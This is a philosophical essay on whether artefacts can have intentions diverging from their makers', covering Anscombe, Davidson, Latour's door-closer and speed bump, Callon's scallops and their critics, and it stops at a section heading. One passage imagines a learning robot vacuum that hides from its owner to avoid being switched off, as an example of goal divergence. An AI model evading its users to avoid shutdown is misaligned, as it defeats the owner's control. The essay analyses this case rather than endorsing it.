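# Can technologies have intentions that diverge from their developers'? Actor-network and posthumanist accounts of machine agency

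## What would it mean for a machine to have intentions of its own?

Philosophers and social scientists who study machine agency ask whether the things people make can act and, if so, whether their aims can differ from their makers' aims. Philosophers call these things artefacts, and they range from the spring on a fire door to an AI system that books flights. The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans machines for fear that they will replace humankind. Academic work on the agency of things grew rapidly about a century later, when sociologists and philosophers began to describe simple devices as taking part in what people do. AI has since made the subject practical, because developers now sell software that receives a goal and works out the steps itself. Here, "developer" means the maker of an AI system, and "designer" means the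 maker of any artefact.

Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "agent", "goal" and "intention". Each word has several meanings, and a claim about machines that is obviously true under one meaning can be surprising or false under another.

### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a purpose that someone holds and acts on. Intentionality is a philosopher's term for something much wider, the property of being about something or directed at it. Beliefs about dinosaurs, hopes for rain and fears of spiders all have intentionality, and so do intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* opens by warning against confusing the two words. They are easy to confuse because both go back to the Latin *intendere*, which an older edition of the entry glosses as being directed towards some goal or thing. Being directed towards a goal sounds like having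 a purpose, but someone may be directed towards a thing merely by thinking of it.

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) gives an example that helps distinguish intention from intentionality. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Both lists are about groceries, so both have intentionality. But if the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. The man's list expresses an intention, which the world ought to match, while the detective's list is a record of what happened.

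Someone struggling with a heavy fire door might say that it "wants to stay shut". Suppose the door has a spring and a sign that reads "Keep shut". The sign is about the door, but only because people gave it that meaning, so it has what philosophers call derived intentionality. It has no intention. The intention to keep the door shut belongs to the building manager, who put up the sign and fitted the spring. The spring pulls the door shut but has neither intentionality nor an intention. Saying that the door wants to stay shut combines the sign's meaning, the manager's intention and the spring's pull, and attributes all three to the door.

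*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) lists sentences that attribute mental states to tools, such as "The door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". Searle thought these sentences prove nothing, because people extend their own purposes into their tools and so find it natural to speak of the tools as having purposes. A well-known 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel gives him some support. People who watched simple shapes move on a screen readily described what the shapes wanted and believed. Talk of a machine's wishes is therefore weak evidence that it has any, but it isn't evidence against them either, and Searle needed a separate, much more contested argument to conclude that computers have none.

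### From making a difference to being answerable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the earliest known use of "agent" in English to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. The word has since gained other senses, which can be arranged in levels.

An agent, in the weakest sense, is anything that makes a difference, such as a fallen tree that diverts traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes that agency in this sense is virtually everywhere.

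The next rung is regulating toward a state. A thermostat senses that the room has cooled and switches the heating on until the room is warm. Some theorists require more than this for agency. In a 2009 account of "minimal agency", Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues required that an agent regulate its dealings with its surroundings and also keep itself in existence through its own metabolism. A bacterium does both, but a thermostat has no metabolism, and they concluded that no artificial system met both requirements.

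The flexible pursuit of a goal is a step above regulation. A dog that finds the back door closed tries the front, and if that fails it barks until somebody comes, changing its means to reach the same outcome. Engineers who speak of "AI agents" often have something like this in mind, though their official definition is looser. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI textbooks define an agent as anything that maps what it senses to what it does, which would include a thermostat, and that such an agent's goals come from outside it. She adds that philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that have deliberated about goals of their own.

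That stricter usage belongs to the rung of acting for reasons, where an agent acts based on what it wants and believes. The top rung is being answerable, which means that others can fairly demand a justification from the agent and blame it if the justification is bad. An agent can act for reasons without being answerable. Infants and many animals, for example, act on purpose, but nobody holds them to account as they would an adult.

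The order is a convenience, and not everyone accepts it. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent, the highest level in this order, without having any intentions.

### The standard view of action

Most philosophers of action have focused on acting for reasons. In Anscombe's influential account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply "I did not know I was doing that".

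Davidson (2001) sharpened the idea in an essay first published in 1963 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He held that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) towards actions of some kind, and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. Davidson called this pair the primary reason and argued that it causes the action. His argument rests on the difference between having a reason for an action and acting because of that reason. A man may want to annoy his neighbour and know that drilling will do it, yet drill only to put up a shelf. He has two reasons to drill, but on Davidson's view he acts for the second because that is the one that caused him to drill.

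Anscombe disagreed with Davidson about causes. Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* that she saw an intention as an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. But both took intentional action to be the basic case, from which all other action derives. What textbooks now call the standard theory developed from Davidson's view. On this theory, roughly, something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way.

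Philosophers have struggled to explain what "in the right way" means. Davidson himself imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought of loosening his grip that his hands go slack. The climber's desire and belief have caused the movement that would rid him of the weight, but he has not acted. Many philosophers, following Michael Bratman, also think that an intention is a separate state, with a role in planning that no combination of desire and belief can fill.

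A view of this kind excludes artefacts. When a fire door closes because a spring pulls it, the pull is a cause but not the door's reason. If there is a reason, it is the building manager's. Anscombe drew a similar contrast between "the stove is burning" and "the man is paying his gas bill". Physically, the man may only be handing over some paper, but the second description makes sense only of a creature that can have a purpose in doing so. Davidson later went further, holding that beliefs and desires require language, which excludes dogs too.

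In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to current AI. They observe that AI agents are not known to have the kind of mental states that philosophers associate with agency, so it remains doubtful whether these systems have agency at all. They prefer to speak of degrees of autonomy, and rank systems by how much control people have handed over, from a program whose model has no influence on what happens next to one that writes and runs new code.

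The exclusion depends, however, on a disputed premise about which systems have beliefs and desires. Realists hold that a system has them only if its internal states represent the world in the right way, and whether any AI system meets that condition is an open question. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of the opposing instrumentalist position, held that we can properly ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so yields successful predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency notes that, on this view, there is no obvious obstacle to machines having them. The entry adds that one can read the standard theory as an account of one important kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds. If so, a machine could pursue a goal without meeting any of Davidson's conditions.

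### Three ways to diverge

Whether a machine's aims can differ from its maker's is a narrower question than whether it can act, and "intentions of its own" also has several meanings. The designers of a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner want clean floors. They choose the minutes it spends cleaning each day as a rough measure of success, and its learning program adjusts its behaviour to increase that number.

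Suppose a vacuum cleaner's motor wakes a baby. This is a divergence in effect, meaning that the artefact has a result its designers did not want. They may have known that the motor was loud, but knowing about a result is different from aiming at it. Davidson gives a simpler example of this difference, in which a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action under several descriptions, and the man's reason explains it only under some of them. Malfunctions are also divergences in effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophy of Technology*, philosophers widely hold that one can define a malfunction only as a mismatch between what a device does and what somebody intended it to do. A vacuum cleaner that blows dust back onto the carpet fails to serve its designers' purpose, but it has not acquired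 a purpose of its own.

The family then discovers that the cat loves chasing the robot, and they start running it on clean floors to keep the cat busy. This is a divergence in use, in which people use the artefact for a purpose other than the designer's.

Suppose, finally, that the owner has to switch the robot off to empty it, and often forgets to switch it on again. After some weeks, the robot starts going under the sofa whenever its bin is nearly full. When the owner blocks the gap under the sofa, it goes under the bed, and when she comes for it at a different hour, it leaves the room. This would be a divergence in goal, because the robot would be pursuing something other than what its designer meant it to pursue.

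The three cases differ in what we must mention to explain the robot's behaviour. We can explain its route without mentioning the baby, and if the parents move the cot to another room, the robot will not follow it. The cat's amusement explains why the robot is running on a clean floor, but only through the family, and once they tire of the game, nothing in the robot will keep it going. The bin is the only case where an outcome that neither the designers nor the family want explains what the robot does, even when the obstacles change, so if anyone has that aim, it is the machine.

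That condition may not hold. The robot may have learned nothing about emptying and merely steer for dark places when it is heavy, in which case the hiding is a clumsy habit and not a sign of an aim. Someone might also object that the designers chose the score, so whatever the robot pursues is indirectly theirs. Even if neither doubt holds up, the robot has only reached the level of flexible pursuit. Nothing in the story suggests that it has reasons, in Davidson's sense, for keeping out of the way. Having an aim of its own requires less than having an intention of its own, so evidence that a machine has the first is not automatically evidence that it has the second.

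### Tools and their critics

All of this conflicts with the instrumental view of technology, which many engineers and users hold without naming it. On this view, tools only carry out human purposes. A client or society supplies the ends, the engineer supplies the means, and if harm results, the fault lies with whoever used the tool badly. The view goes together with the thesis that technology is value-neutral, which Joseph Pitt has defended by arguing that artefacts are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value. The instrumental view can easily explain divergence in use, and can attribute most divergence in effect to ignorance or carelessness. Divergence in goal is harder for it to explain, because the end would come from neither client nor user.

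Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis, because an artefact's design makes some goals easier to reach and others harder. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the artefact itself has goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on technology objects, with some justification, that calling technologies moral agents is often just an emphatic way of denying that they are neutral.

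Three schools go further in opposing the instrumental view. Actor-network theory (ANT) developed in the early 1980s, largely in Paris, around Michel Callon and Bruno Latour. Its practitioners describe action as something linked people and things produce together, and they call anything that affects a course of action, human or not, an "actant".

The theory of technological mediation goes back to the American philosopher Don Ihde's work of the late 1970s, and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has developed it since 2000. Its central claim is that artefacts carry out their users' wishes but also shape what those users perceive and do.

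Posthumanism is a family of views that deny that agency and thought belong only to separate human subjects. It took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, following writers such as Donna Haraway. It differs from transhumanism, whose supporters want to enhance humans with technology.

These schools and the philosophers of action use "agency" for different rungs of the ladder. Latour uses it for the bottom rung, where making a difference is enough, so his claim that a door-closer acts does not contradict Searle's claim that a door understands nothing. Verbeek accepts much of what Latour says about the influence of things, but refuses to treat people and artefacts as equals in moral agency. Many posthumanists would object to the ladder itself, because it assumes that a single item, such as a person or a vacuum cleaner, can be ranked on its own. The choice of rung also determines which of the vacuum cleaner's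 divergences matter. If making a difference is enough for agency, the robot acts as an agent even when it wakes the baby. The robot can have a goal that differs from its designers' only from the rung of flexible pursuit upwards.

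## What does actor-network theory mean when it says that things act?

Actor-network theorists have argued for their weak sense of agency mostly through case studies, and one of the best known concerns a door-closer. Latour's 1992 paper *Where Are the Missing Masses?* starts from a handwritten notice that appeared one freezing February on the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a Paris building where a group of historians of science worked. The notice read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". "Groom" is a French trade name for an automatic door-closer.

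Latour thought sociology had left out the role of objects. Sociologists explain orderly behaviour by social ties and moral rules, which he thought were too weak to produce it. He compared his colleagues to cosmologists searching for the universe's missing mass, and suggested that they would find theirs in ordinary objects. He gave the example of his own car. One morning he decided to drive without a seat belt, but after twenty seconds of the car's alarm he gave in and fastened it. A policeman watching from the pavement would have seen him obeying the law, but not that the alarm had made him do it.

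### From the hinge to the hydraulic closer

Latour uses a hinged door to show how things act. People can't pass through a solid wall, but a hole in it lets in cold, noise and rats. A hinged door solves most of this problem. To show how much the hinge does, Latour compares the work people would have to do without a door with the work they do now. Without one, they would have to break through the wall each time they wanted to enter and then rebuild it behind them. With one, they only have to give the door a gentle push. The difference is the hinge's contribution. Latour generalizes this into a test, in which we find out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were missing. He calls the transfer of the work to the hinge "delegation".

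Hinges do not close doors, though, and visitors forget to close them. The building could hire a porter, so management would have to discipline one person instead of hundreds. But a porter costs money, the job is dull, and someone who has been reliable for two months may still fall asleep on the sixty-second day. A porter also needs supervision every day, while a hinge needs almost no work after the carpenter fits it, apart from some oil now and then.

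A strong spring closes the door every time, but it slams it. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front, while strangers get bloody noses. Latour borrows the term "prescription" from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich for the behaviour that a device imposes on the people who use it. Akrich's related term, "script", refers to the assumptions about users that designers build into an object, much as a film script assumes a cast. The spring's script assumes a nimble adult who knows the door.

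Latour's favourite is the hydraulic door closer. Its piston takes energy from each person who opens the door and releases it slowly, so the door shuts firmly without hitting anyone. This makes the door harder to push, and neither his small nephews nor his grandmother could open it unaided. Furniture removers and people carrying packages also struggle because it will not stay open. Latour says that such doors discriminate against these people, a phrase he takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Some of them wedge the door open with a foot or a rolled-up carpet.

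Nobody at La Villette need have wanted to keep grandmothers out, so their exclusion is a divergence in effect. Latour's test is good at revealing such effects because it makes people list who does what. It could not reveal a divergence in goal, because it starts from a job set by the people in the building, such as keeping the heat in, and identifies who or what does it. The test measures how much work a thing saves for somebody who already has a purpose. A hill that shelters a village from the north wind would also pass, since without it the villagers would have to build a wall.

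Latour does not think scripts determine what people do. A pedestrian can cross on red, and actual users may be very different from the ones the designers imagined.

### The groom on strike

Latour expected sociologists to dismiss the notice as a projection of human traits onto a cold object. He replied that the closer is already anthropomorphic, playing on the Greek words for "human" and "shape", in three senses: people made it, it permanently takes a person's place, and it shapes people, who must adapt to it to get through the door. He concluded that the notice describes the closer's behaviour accurately.

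All three senses are true of the closer, and none of them involves wanting anything. The closer had malfunctioned, which differs from a strike because strikers stop work in order to get something, so Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to them. Latour jokes about what the closer might be claiming (pension payments, landscaped offices), and the joke works because the closer has no demands. The notice does capture the effect on the people inside, who had hoped never to think about the door again and now had to.

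Latour's more serious argument is that someone who calls a device a "mere automatism" has chosen a way of portraying it just as much as someone who calls it a loving creature. He illustrates this with a sixteenth-century meat roaster in the hospital at Beaune. A little figure called le Petit Bertrand smiles, moves his head and appears to turn the spit, but the force comes from a heavy stone that the cook winds up with a handle. The mechanism would turn the spit exactly as before without the figure. For Latour, whether an object has a face is a matter of style and doesn't change the work it does.

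This is correct but incomplete. Latour can explain why children who credit the figure with the work have picked the wrong part, because he knows where the force comes from. But he cannot similarly explain why they would be wrong to think that the stone wanted the meat cooked.

### The scallops that did not anchor

The door-closer does more or less what its makers designed it to do until it breaks. Latour's colleague Michel Callon studied a project in which the nonhumans never reliably did what people had planned. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine biologists who tried to farm scallops in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Dredging, starfish and hard winters had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, and the stock at St Brieuc was shrinking too. At a conference in Brest in 1972, the biologists described a technique they had seen in Japan. Scallop larvae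 there anchor themselves to collectors hung in the sea, grow out of reach of predators, and finish growing on the sea bed, where fishermen harvest them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether the local species, *Pecten maximus*, would anchor.

Callon calls what followed a "translation", because the biologists had to turn the goals of several other parties into support for their own research. He divides it into four stages, which can overlap.

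In the first, problematisation, the biologists used reports and articles to set out who the other parties were and what they wanted. The fishermen wanted a long-term income and other scientists wanted knowledge. Callon deliberately describes the scallops in the same terms, as wanting to survive. The biologists then argued that nobody could succeed without knowing how scallops anchor, which made their project what Callon calls an "obligatory passage point".

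He calls the next stage "interessement", from the Latin for being in between, because one party secures another by cutting it off from rival connections. The biologists sank lines of fine-meshed bags, which separated the larvae from starfish, strong currents and dredges. They relied on meetings, publications and graphs of the falling stock to secure the fishermen's representatives and the other scientists.

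If interessement succeeds, the parties take up their roles, which Callon calls enrolment. Enrolling the larvae took a good deal of trial and error. They anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and more often in the last five metres above the sea floor. They developed slowly on straw, broom and vegetable horsehair, which stopped the water from circulating. Callon describes this as negotiating with the scallops. The human parties were easier to enrol. The scientists asked only that the biologists acknowledge earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

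In the last stage, mobilisation, a few individuals stood for many. About a hundred larvae had anchored, and at Brest in November 1974 the biologists presented them as evidence about the whole species. Callon compares counting larvae to counting votes, since each count entitles somebody to speak for a silent population.

The alliance did not last. In the following years the biologists put down their collectors again, but no larvae entered them. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen plundered the protected area where the first larvae had grown into scallops, despite what their representatives had agreed. Callon calls both episodes mutinies and writes that the larvae "refuse to enter the collectors".

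The larvae clearly did not play their assigned part in the project, which depended on them as much as on the fishermen, but they are a poor example of nonhumans with a contrary aim. Callon uses the same word for what the larvae and the fishermen did, but gives different kinds of explanation. He explains the fishermen's raid by their preference for a catch now over a hypothetical reward later. The biologists' explanation of the empty collectors refers to water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, and does not mention any aim of the larvae.

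### Actants, symmetry and a minimal notion of agency

Callon chose his vocabulary deliberately. The sociologist David Bloor had asked his colleagues to explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same terms, a rule he called symmetry. Callon's "generalised symmetry" extends the rule to nature and society, so anyone describing a controversy must use the same terms for the scallops as for the fishermen. He adds that observers should not take sides, censor what the parties say about society, or assume in advance where nature ends and society begins. He also admits that many other vocabularies were possible and that his own is no more valid than the rest. When he writes that larvae "refuse", he is therefore following his rule of using the same terms for them as for people, not reporting a discovery about larvae.

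The word "actant" serves the same purpose. It comes from the literary theorist A. J. Greimas, who used it for six basic roles in a story (Critical Posthumanism, 2018). In a fairy tale, the helper can be a magic sword or a loyal friend. Bennett explains in *Vibrant Matter* that, in Latour's version, observers infer an actant's abilities from what it does instead of assuming them beforehand.

So far these are rules for describing things, and scholars disagree about whether they are also claims about what things are. *Material Agency*, a philosophical paper, attributes the stronger position to Latour. On this view, if a person and a device work together so closely that we could as credibly give the device the role we normally give the person, their contributions do not differ in principle.

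Edwin Sayes defended a more modest reading in a 2014 article in *Social Studies of Science*, which David Banks reviewed for The Society Pages. Sayes explained that ANT's term "nonhuman" excludes purely symbolic entities, supernatural entities, and entities so large that they include both humans and nonhumans. He then distinguished four senses in which the remaining nonhumans have agency.

In one sense, nonhumans make human society possible by helping social relations last. Banks gives the example of a well-worn hiking trail, which guides walkers so that no park official has to lead them. In a second sense, nonhumans are mediators, which change the people who deal with them rather than simply standing in for people, and sometimes make an arrangement less stable. In a third, they are members of moral and political associations. Sayes meant that people's moral choices depend on more than logic,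 norms and the threat of legal sanction, not that nonhumans have morals or a will. In a fourth, nonhumans gather actors from different times and places. Banks's example is Robert Moses, who died in 1981 but still affects people's commutes through the many New York highways he planned.

Sayes concluded that ANT has a "minimal conception of agency", in which making a difference is enough, and that it separates agency from intentionality, subjectivity and free will. On this reading, ANT leaves open whether things have intentions, because the question plays no part in deciding what counts as an actor. Latour (2014), in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, called Sayes's article "very balanced and extremely interesting", which suggests that he did not think it had weakened his position.

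This reading calls for some caution. Sayes, who describes his own account as partisan, treats ANT as a methodology, whereas Elder-Vass, in *Actor-network theory*, denies that it is one and groups it with broadly philosophical approaches. Latour also seems to want more than a rule for writing case studies when he asks in the door-closer paper whether such devices are not "our brethren" and do not deserve consideration. Even so, neither the story of the door nor that of the scallops needs anything stronger than the minimal notion.

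This minimal notion of agency limits the questions ANT can answer. Sayes conceded that ANT cannot give a general account of how humans and nonhumans vary across times and places, and in his reply to Banks he added that it rules out the question of who is responsible. ANT also cannot answer whether a machine's aims might differ from its maker's. An actor-network theorist can record that something departed from the plan, but the minimal notion gives no way to tell whether the departure served an aim.

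### The dispute over symmetry

In 1992, both sides of the argument over symmetry appeared in one volume, *Science as Practice and Culture*. Its editor, Andrew Pickering, had his own doubt about symmetry because he thought that people plan for the future in a way that things do not. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) criticized the examples of the scallops and the door-closer. The title refers to a game in which players stand in the road and the last to jump clear of the traffic wins. Collins and Yearley thought that sociologists of science had been competing in a similar way to hold the most radical position.

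Harry Collins and Steven Yearley belonged to a school that explains why scientists come to accept a claim without appealing to whether it is true. A sociologist of this school would explain the biologists' success in 1974 by who persuaded whom, and would not ask whether larvae anchor. Collins and Yearley object that Callon makes the larvae's behaviour part of his explanation, so he has to know how larvae behave, which is a question for marine biology. He can either defer to the biologists, which hands the description of things back to scientists, or speak about scallops on his own authority, which is less than theirs. Either way, they argue, the radical theory ends up with an old-fashioned account of science.

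Callon's text supports this objection. He writes that whether anchorage exists can be settled only at the end of the story, and that the three researchers are the ones who reveal it. His reasons for the empty collectors also come from them. The objection establishes that ANT has no independent access to what things do. This is a serious loss for a sociologist who wants to explain science without relying on it. The consequence is more limited for anyone who wants to know whether a machine has aims. An actor-network theorist who describes the machine as an actor takes the facts from engineers, so the description adds no evidence about the machine.

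Collins and Yearley also complained that symmetry loses what is distinctive about human action. Collins had argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that machines can take over tasks that people already perform in a machine-like way, where the same movements work every time. Closing a door can be such a task, but a porter also notices an old woman coming and holds the door for her, and he understands that a visitor who has stopped on the threshold to shake out an umbrella means to come in. Latour's test compares the porter with the spring by the work each saves, so the porter's attention and understanding appear in it, if at all, as a list of people whom the spring inconveniences.

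This comparison between a porter and a spring shows that two things can produce the same result without acting in the same way. It does not show that only humans can act with understanding, because another machine might have understanding that the spring lacks.

In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) understood their critics to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They replied that these critics recognised only two sources of explanation, nature and society, and so had to see any credit given to the scallops as a surrender to biologists. Latour and Callon wanted to explain how scientists and engineers come to draw the line between nature and society. They denied having claimed that scallops can vote or that door-closers should receive social benefits. They wanted a common vocabulary for both sides of the line, which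 they made by using words from each side to describe the other.

The denial should settle whether ANT ascribes intentions to things, but it does not answer the complaint about human action. Anyone who writes that larvae and fishermen both "refused" still needs a way to add that the fishermen had reasons. Defenders of ANT often say that symmetry is only a starting point, and that investigators are free to discover differences. That is a fair defence of a rule of method, but an investigator who discovers such a difference will have to drop the common vocabulary to report it.

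### Putting intention back

Trevor Pinch raised the different problem of how anyone can tell what has been delegated to what. He was a founder of the "social construction of technology", an approach that explains technologies by the meanings social groups give them. *On making infrastructure visible* (Pinch, 2009) draws on his time as president of a housing association in Ithaca, New York.

Pinch argues that talk of delegation mystifies the simple fact that things have always affected people directly, as a wall does when someone walks into it. He thinks Latour's claim that a speed bump has taken over the message "slow down" sounds convincing because a road sign has already put the intention into words. So he looked for a case in which the intention was less clear. His neighbour had replaced a wooden fence with a buried wire that gives the dog a shock through its collar, and had then put up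 a sign saying "Invisible Fence". Pinch could not tell which intention, if any, the neighbour had delegated to the sign. It might reassure passers-by that the dog was under control, or protect the owner against a lawsuit. One person told him it was just an advertisement for the company, while another said that owners need it while they are training the dog.

Pinch also complains that the idea of delegation applies so widely that it soon becomes trivial. Road builders can tunnel through a hill, so where they chose a bend, one could say that they delegated their intention to the bend, and that they delegated the job of supporting cars to the road surface. He makes a similar complaint about Verbeek's point that microwave ovens affect whether people eat together. Microwaves also hum, take up space, burn people's hands, ruin croissants and boost the sale of freezers, and Pinch asks why an analyst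 should pick out one effect over the others.

Pinch's own method is to look for places where people argue. The association wanted to pave the edge of the road with cobbles. The uncomfortable surface would push cyclists into the main carriageway, where a traffic consultant thought they would be safer. One cyclist protested that the planners seemed to want to use cyclists as speed bumps. The quarrel revealed what the cobbles were for and who objected to them. If the planners win, Pinch expects that people will eventually forget that a human decision lies behind the discomfort. He wants sociologists to recover such decisions and put intention and meaning back at the centre of their subject.

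Pinch makes a good case that people cannot reliably read an intention off an object, since he had to guess at the intention behind even a sign with words on it. This counts against inferring a machine's purposes from its effects alone. His charge of mystification is weaker. He says that delegating morality to a thing means imputing intentionality to it, but people have only handed the hinge a task, and they can do that without handing over an intention. His method also misses a door that shuts out grandmothers if no grandmother complains.

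He writes that even if a car could detect speed bumps and slow down for them, a human would still have programmed it and made the decision. This premise limits how far his argument applies, because it is true if an engineer wrote the rule but less obvious if the car learned the rule from examples.

### Agency by degrees

The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed a compromise in 2002. They thought it unhelpful to ask simply whether machines can act, so they distinguished three levels of agency that apply to both people and machines. At the causal level, something brings about a change. At the contingent level, it could also have behaved differently, either by selecting from preset options or by generating its own. At the intentional level, aims and reasons guide what it does.

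On this scale, the spring at La Villette has only causal agency. A lift door has a little contingency as well if it reopens when it meets a foot and, after several attempts, sounds a buzzer and closes slowly. A porter can act at all three levels, though he may sometimes close the door from habit. This compromise preserves ANT's claim that springs and larvae make a difference, while restoring the distinction between a spring and a porter that Collins, Yearley and Pinch wanted to keep.

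Something can act at the contingent level without pursuing a goal. A die could have landed differently, and a door with a loose wire could have behaved differently. If the robot vacuum cleaner that hides when its bin is full really is pursuing an outcome, it does more than the contingent level requires but less than acting for reasons requires. The three levels include no separate step for this flexible pursuit of a goal.

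Actor-network theorists would probably also object that the scale grades one machine at a time. Latour observes that a door-closer closes the door only if visitors arrive and push it open, and they arrive only if there are maps, roads and a reason to come. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, similarly criticise AI researchers for treating agency purely as a property of an individual system. The objection is sound when applied to effects, because nobody can predict what a closer will do to people without knowing who uses the door. It is less persuasive about goals. The robot can hide only if there is a sofa to hide under and an owner who comes looking, but the owner wants to find it, so any aim of staying hidden does not belong to the household as a whole.

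## How does a technology come to serve purposes its designers did not choose?

The door at La Villette served a purpose that people had already chosen, which was to keep out the cold. Latour later argued that people's purposes can themselves change when they use a device to achieve them. He made this argument in three lectures, condensed into *On Technical Mediation* (1994), and again in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He uses "mediation" to mean that a device changes an action as well as helping people carry it out. He distinguishes four kinds of mediation: interference, composition, blackboxing and delegation.

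### The gun and the gunman

Latour introduces interference with two American slogans. Supporters of gun control say guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) answers that people kill people. On a crude reading of the first slogan, the gun does the killing, because holding it can turn a good citizen into a criminal. On a crude reading of the NRA's answer, the gun adds only speed, because the killer would have killed anyway with a knife or his fists. Latour admits he is caricaturing both sides, but thinks each slogan contains a real theory of what tools do.

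In Latour's account, an angry man (Agent 1) wants revenge (Goal 1) but is not strong enough to take it. He interrupts his plan to get a gun (Agent 2), which Latour also credits with a goal. Man and gun together form a new, composite agent, which may pursue one of three goals. It may return to the man's goal, in which case the gun was only a tool, as the NRA claims. It may shift to the gun's goal, so that the gun's script replaces the man's plan and he becomes the instrument. Or it may pursue a new goal that neither of them started with, which Latour considers the most common result. His example is someone who only wanted to injure another person but who, with a gun in his hand, now wants to kill.

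Latour calls this change of goals "translation", as Callon did in the study of the scallops. He holds that it changes both the man and the gun. The man is a different person with the gun in his hand, and the gun is different when it is pointed at someone who is screaming than when it is in a pocket. Latour concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants share the responsibility.

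The argument requires the gun to have a goal in the same sense as the man, and Latour passes over this quickly. He writes that agents of either sort can have "goals (or functions, as engineers prefer to say)", but the two differ. A function is what a thing is for, and a gun has one because people design, sell and use it for shooting. A goal often shows in what an agent does when its first attempt fails, as when a dog tries another door. If the gun jams, it does nothing further to bring about any outcome, but the man may reach for a knife, in which case he probably wants his victim dead, or run off relieved, in which case perhaps he doesn't.

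The same difficulty affects Latour's list of outcomes. If the gun's function is to kill, a man who comes to want to kill has adopted the gun's goal, not a new one. His example produces a new goal only if the gun's function is narrower, such as firing bullets. We can describe the function either way, and we can't tell from anything the gun does which description is right.

Latour's remaining claim is that what the man wants may depend on what he is holding. This is plausible, and some supporters of gun control rely on a similar claim. But it is a psychological claim about the man, and Latour offers little evidence for it beyond asking who has never wanted to stab someone or something while holding a knife.

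### Chimpanzees, projectors and speed bumps

Composition concerns who performs an action. A chimpanzee that cannot reach a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt, and stops to sharpen it. The sharpening is a small project inside a larger one, and most inventions contain many such layers. Latour credits the action to both chimp and stick, writing that together they "reach" the banana. He likewise attributes flying to the US Air Force rather than to its B-52s, since flying also takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters.

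He allows that we may still call one of the parties the prime mover. He also considers the objection that women make computer chips but no computer has ever made a woman. He replies that common sense is an unsafe guide here, and that even the prime mover acts only through everything else involved. That is true, but it concedes a good deal, because the chimpanzee's interest in the banana explains why the stick got sharper, and nothing about the stick explains that interest.

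Composition helps explain how technologies depart from their designers' purposes. Each layer brings in materials and people that the designer did not choose, and Latour mentions that the original goal can get lost among the subtasks. For example, someone who sets out to put up a shelf may spend the afternoon sorting screws.

Such changes are hard to trace because of what Latour calls "blackboxing", the process that normally keeps a technology's parts and their histories out of sight. During a lecture, nobody pays attention to the overhead projector while it is working. When it breaks down, repairers gather round and open it, and the single unnoticed object becomes a lens, a bulb and many other parts, each with its own history.

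A technology's purposes can be hidden from its users, just as its parts can. In *Morality and Technology* (2002), Latour describes a desk whose maker had arranged that no drawer would open unless the other two were completely shut. He never learned why, and the firm had gone bankrupt long before, but he obeyed the rule twenty times a day for ten years. The maker may have wanted to stop the desk from tipping over. Whatever the reason, the mechanism kept working after the firm was gone. Someone who didn't know about the maker might attribute the rule to the desk's own stubbornness, when it actually came from a human purpose.

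Latour considers delegation the most important kind of mediation, and his example is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers might slow down for a warning sign to avoid endangering students, but they slow down for a speed bump to protect their car's suspension. Latour thinks more people respond to the second reason because selfishness is more common than respect for the law, "at least in France". The chancellor sees the cars slow down and does not care why. The concrete stays in place day and night after the engineers have gone home. The French call a speed bump a "sleeping policeman", and Latour says it is full of engineers, chancellors and lawmakers.

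Here the designers get what they wanted, and the driver's purpose changes, though less than Latour suggests. In Davidson's terms, the driver already had a pro attitude towards keeping the car undamaged, and the bump supplied a new belief, that driving over it fast would cause damage. The driver now slows down for a different reason, but no purpose had to pass from the bump to the driver.

The bump also has results that the engineers probably didn't want. It slows an ambulance as much as a student late for class, and it still slows drivers in August, when the campus is empty. A real policeman would wave the ambulance through. In his 2002 essay, Latour remarks that nobody knows exactly what traffic-calming devices do. People introduce them for a simple function, he writes, and end up with a long dispute that finishes in the highest administrative court or in hospital. The bump's effects diverge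 from what its makers would have wanted because concrete cannot adjust to the situation.

### Changing the end with the means

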